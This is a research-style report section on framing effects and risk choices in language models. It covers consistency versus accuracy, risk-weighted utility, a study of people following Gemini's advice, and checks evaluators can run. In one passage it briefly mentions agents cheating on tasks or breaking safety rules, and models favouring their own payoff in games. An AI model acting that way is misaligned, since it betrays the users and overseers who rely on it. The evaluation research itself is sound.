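Asking the same question again gives false reassurance for a similar reason. It shows how much the answers vary when the wording stays fixed, but not how much they depend on the wording. In Zhang and colleagues' study, answers disagreed in 7% of comparisons with the same wording and in 34% with opposite wordings. A user could get ten identical answers to a gain-worded question and still get different advice from the loss-worded version.

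### Why consistency is not enough

Arkes and colleagues use an extreme example to show that consistent beliefs can be badly wrong. Someone who thinks there is a 99% chance that HIV does not cause AIDS, and a 1% chance that it does, has consistent beliefs. Someone who puts those chances at 1% and 99.9% has inconsistent beliefs, because the chances add up to more than 100%, but is much closer to the truth and would make better medical decisions.

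A survey of academics, almost all of them economists, gives some evidence that beliefs can be consistent without being accurate. *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians* (Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer, 2016) compared the consistency and accuracy of their beliefs about prostate cancer screening. According to Arkes and colleagues, the correlation between consistency and accuracy among the 125 respondents was zero, and the most consistent respondent had the least accurate beliefs. This is one small study, and it concerns beliefs rather than choices between gambles.

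*Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality* (Gigerenzer, 2019) limits the axioms of rational choice to "small worlds", in which every possible future and its consequences are known. A lottery question describes a small world, but a request for career advice does not. A model could therefore score well on lotteries and still overlook what matters most to the user.

Inconsistency can still be harmful. If two wordings describe the same situation and the user has the same aims, "yes" and "no" can't both be the best advice unless the options are equally good. A contradiction is therefore evidence that the model made a mistake, though giving the same answer both times isn't evidence that it is right.

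### When a different answer for losses is right

A user may have good reason to care about falling below a particular level. In one of Mikaelson and colleagues' scenarios, a pension fund for teachers can earn a fixed return or take an even chance of earning 12% or 2% a year. In one reply, Claude Opus 5 chose a fixed 6% over the gamble, which averages 7%. It explained that the fund exists to pay the pensions it has promised, and that a surplus would help less than a shortfall would hurt. A model that ignored this to maximise the average return might serve the fund badly.

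Tversky and Kahneman's racetrack example is less clear. A gambler who has lost $140 during the afternoon considers a $10 bet on a long shot. The gambler can see the bet as either winning $140 or losing $10, or as finishing the day either even or $150 down. Prospect theory predicts more risk-taking with the second view. The gambler probably would not want an adviser to encourage the bet for that reason.

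A researcher could separate a real concern from an effect of wording by stating the concern in the question. If both versions of the pension question include how much the fund must pay out, a model that bases its answer on that obligation should give the same answer to both. If the answers still differ, the obligation can't explain the difference.

Some philosophers also reject expected utility as the standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls it the prevailing theory but lists risk aversion among four major challenges to it. One rival is the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, which *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) explains. The theory starts from a gamble's worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of getting at least that much. For a gamble with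 outcomes x (the worse) and y (the better, with probability p), the value is

u(x) + r(p) × [u(y) − u(x)]

When r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. A function below p makes the agent more cautious, and it can justify the usual answers to the Allais problem. Take r(p) = p^1.25 and let utility equal money. The gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing is then worth

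0.99^1.25 × 2,400 + 0.33^1.25 × 100 = 2,395

This is less than the sure 2,400. In the other choice, a 33% chance of 2,500 is worth 625 and a 34% chance of 2,400 is worth 623, so the agent switches to the larger prize. By Buchak's standard, a model that gives these answers is not irrational.

This defence covers the certainty effect but not the framing effect, because Buchak's theory, like expected utility theory, gives the same value to two descriptions of the same outcomes and probabilities. The defence doesn't justify choosing the dominated pair either, since Rabin and Weizsäcker know of no theory that would allow someone who considers both decisions together to choose it.

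*Against extensionality* goes further and argues that some framing effects are rational, particularly outside the laboratory. The case seems strongest when people have compared several ways of seeing a problem and have reasons for preferring one. It is weaker when a model answers differently because a user wrote "40% chance of failure" instead of "60% chance of success".

When researchers use a model to simulate human participants, however, a consistent model would be a poor substitute because it would miss effects that people show. A good simulation must also match the size of those effects, not just their direction. In DeKay's recent experiment, people's framing gap on the standard disease problem was about 24 points, and all six models in Chandramouli and Gernand's test had larger gaps without cards. The scenarios were not identical, but the comparison suggests that a model can exaggerate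 a human bias.

### Whether people follow inconsistent advice

Inconsistent advice does harm only if people act on it. In August 2025, the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British research organisation, gave 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States a series of decisions, some with advice from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) reports that the advice often helped people who had to consult the model before answering:

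- Having already paid more for a meeting room made people 29 percentage points more likely to keep it without advice, and 16 points more likely with it.
- After one bad journey, people were 32 points more likely to switch to a route that made drivers late more often. With advice, the difference was 10 points.
- Changing an irrelevant number shifted the median estimate of daily births in the United States by 24,000 without advice and by 2,000 with it.

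One result was the opposite. Participants chose between a cheap online magazine subscription and a $125 subscription to both the print and online editions. Some also saw a decoy, the print edition alone for $125, which is plainly worse than getting both for the same price. The decoy made the $125 bundle more popular among people who had to consult the model, but not among people who received no advice.

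BIT found a possible reason in its own trials of the model. When there was no decoy, the model warned that the expensive bundle might be a pricing trick. When BIT added the decoy, an option that nobody should want, the model identified it as a way to push people towards the bundle but then recommended the bundle as the most logical choice. People's choices shifted in the same direction as the advice.

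This is the best available evidence that people adopt a model's inconsistency, but it has limits. Only 70% of the people who had to consult the model finished the survey, compared with 94% of those who did not use it, so the groups may have differed by the end. The choices were hypothetical, and none of the tasks compared gain and loss wording. The effects of the advice also did not carry over to two later questions that participants answered without the model.

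Zhang and colleagues' human raters judged the advice but did not have to act on it. To test the effect on behavior directly, researchers would randomly give people gain-worded or loss-worded advice about a real choice and record what they did. They could also ask whether people suspected that the wording had affected the advice. There seems to be no such study yet. There also seems to be no study of whether models that score other models' answers or people's applications give different scores when "succeeds 80% of the time" is changed to "fails 20% of the time."

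### Whether lottery choices predict other behaviour

A lottery test is useful for deciding whether to trust a model only if it predicts what the model does elsewhere. Mikaelson and colleagues compared models' answers about plain numerical gambles with their answers about realistic scenarios. Scenario details shifted the choices of older models such as GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 10 to 13 of 21 conditions. They shifted the choices of those models' successors in at most one condition, which involved a pension fund. For these newer models, plain gambles were therefore a good guide to most of the scenarios, but not to the pension fund scenario.

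An evaluator who tested Claude Opus 5 only with tokens would have missed its shift toward caution in realistic scenarios. Its answers barely moved from its baseline in the eight conditions that used tokens, but it became more cautious in nine of the thirteen realistic scenarios. Even the realistic scenarios were written questions, and Mikaelson and colleagues warn that lottery answers may not predict how a model behaves as an agent, such as whether it cheats on a task or breaks a safety rule.

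Research on preferences other than risk also gives reason for caution. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated models' preferences from dedicated questions and then observed the models in strategic games, where they favoured their own payoff more than their earlier answers predicted. Choices in one game were useful for predicting choices in another, so it may help to test a model on tasks close to its intended use. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) had models choose travel options for users and found that the information in the prompt could greatly change what the models appeared to value.

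*Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the economic distinction between stated and revealed preferences to this problem. A stated preference is a principle that a model gives in reply to a general question, and a revealed preference is the pattern in its choices in concrete situations. Most lottery tests fall between the two, because the model makes a choice but the choice has no consequences. There is still no evidence that a framing gap on lotteries predicts a gap in real tasks.

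### What a user or evaluator can check

A user can check for this inconsistency by reversing the wording in a new conversation, replacing a 60% chance of success with a 40% chance of failure. Asking once may not be enough to reveal it. Based on GPT-4.1's answer shares in the test without cards, one answer to the loss wording would match the gain-worded answer 38% of the time, but three would all match it only about 5% of the time. Repeating a question is therefore more useful with the reversed wording than with the original.

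If the answers differ, the user can state both probabilities and both parts of each outcome, such as how many people live and how many die. When several decisions affect the same budget, listing the combined results before asking also helps, as in the lawsuit table. In Rabin and Weizsäcker's version of the original problem, nearly everyone chose the better option when they were shown the combined results.

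An evaluator can run a fuller set of checks:

| Check | What to change | What would be a bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Both wordings | Describe the same outcomes as gains and as losses | The preferred option changes |
| Both signs | Turn every gain into an equal loss | Answers about losses are less repeatable or depend more on option order |
| Repetition | Nothing | Answers disagree, counted separately for gains and for losses |
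| Paired decisions | Ask about a gain and a loss separately, then add up the results | Another combination is better at the same odds |

An agent that maximises expected value also switches options between gains and losses, so a switch is not a bad sign by itself. The evaluator should report results for gains and losses separately, because an average over both can hide a problem with either.

The paired check also expresses inconsistency as an amount of money. GPT-4.1 valued an even chance of winning 20 tokens at 7.57 tokens. Nobody has published the matching figure for losses, but if it mirrored the one for gains, the model would take a sure 7.6 tokens over the chance of winning 20, and would risk losing 20 to avoid a sure loss of 7.6. Together, those choices give an even chance of gaining 7.6 or losing 12.4. The opposite choices give an even chance of gaining 12.4 or losing 7.6. The inconsistency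 would therefore cost the model 4.8 tokens, almost a quarter of the prize, in either outcome.
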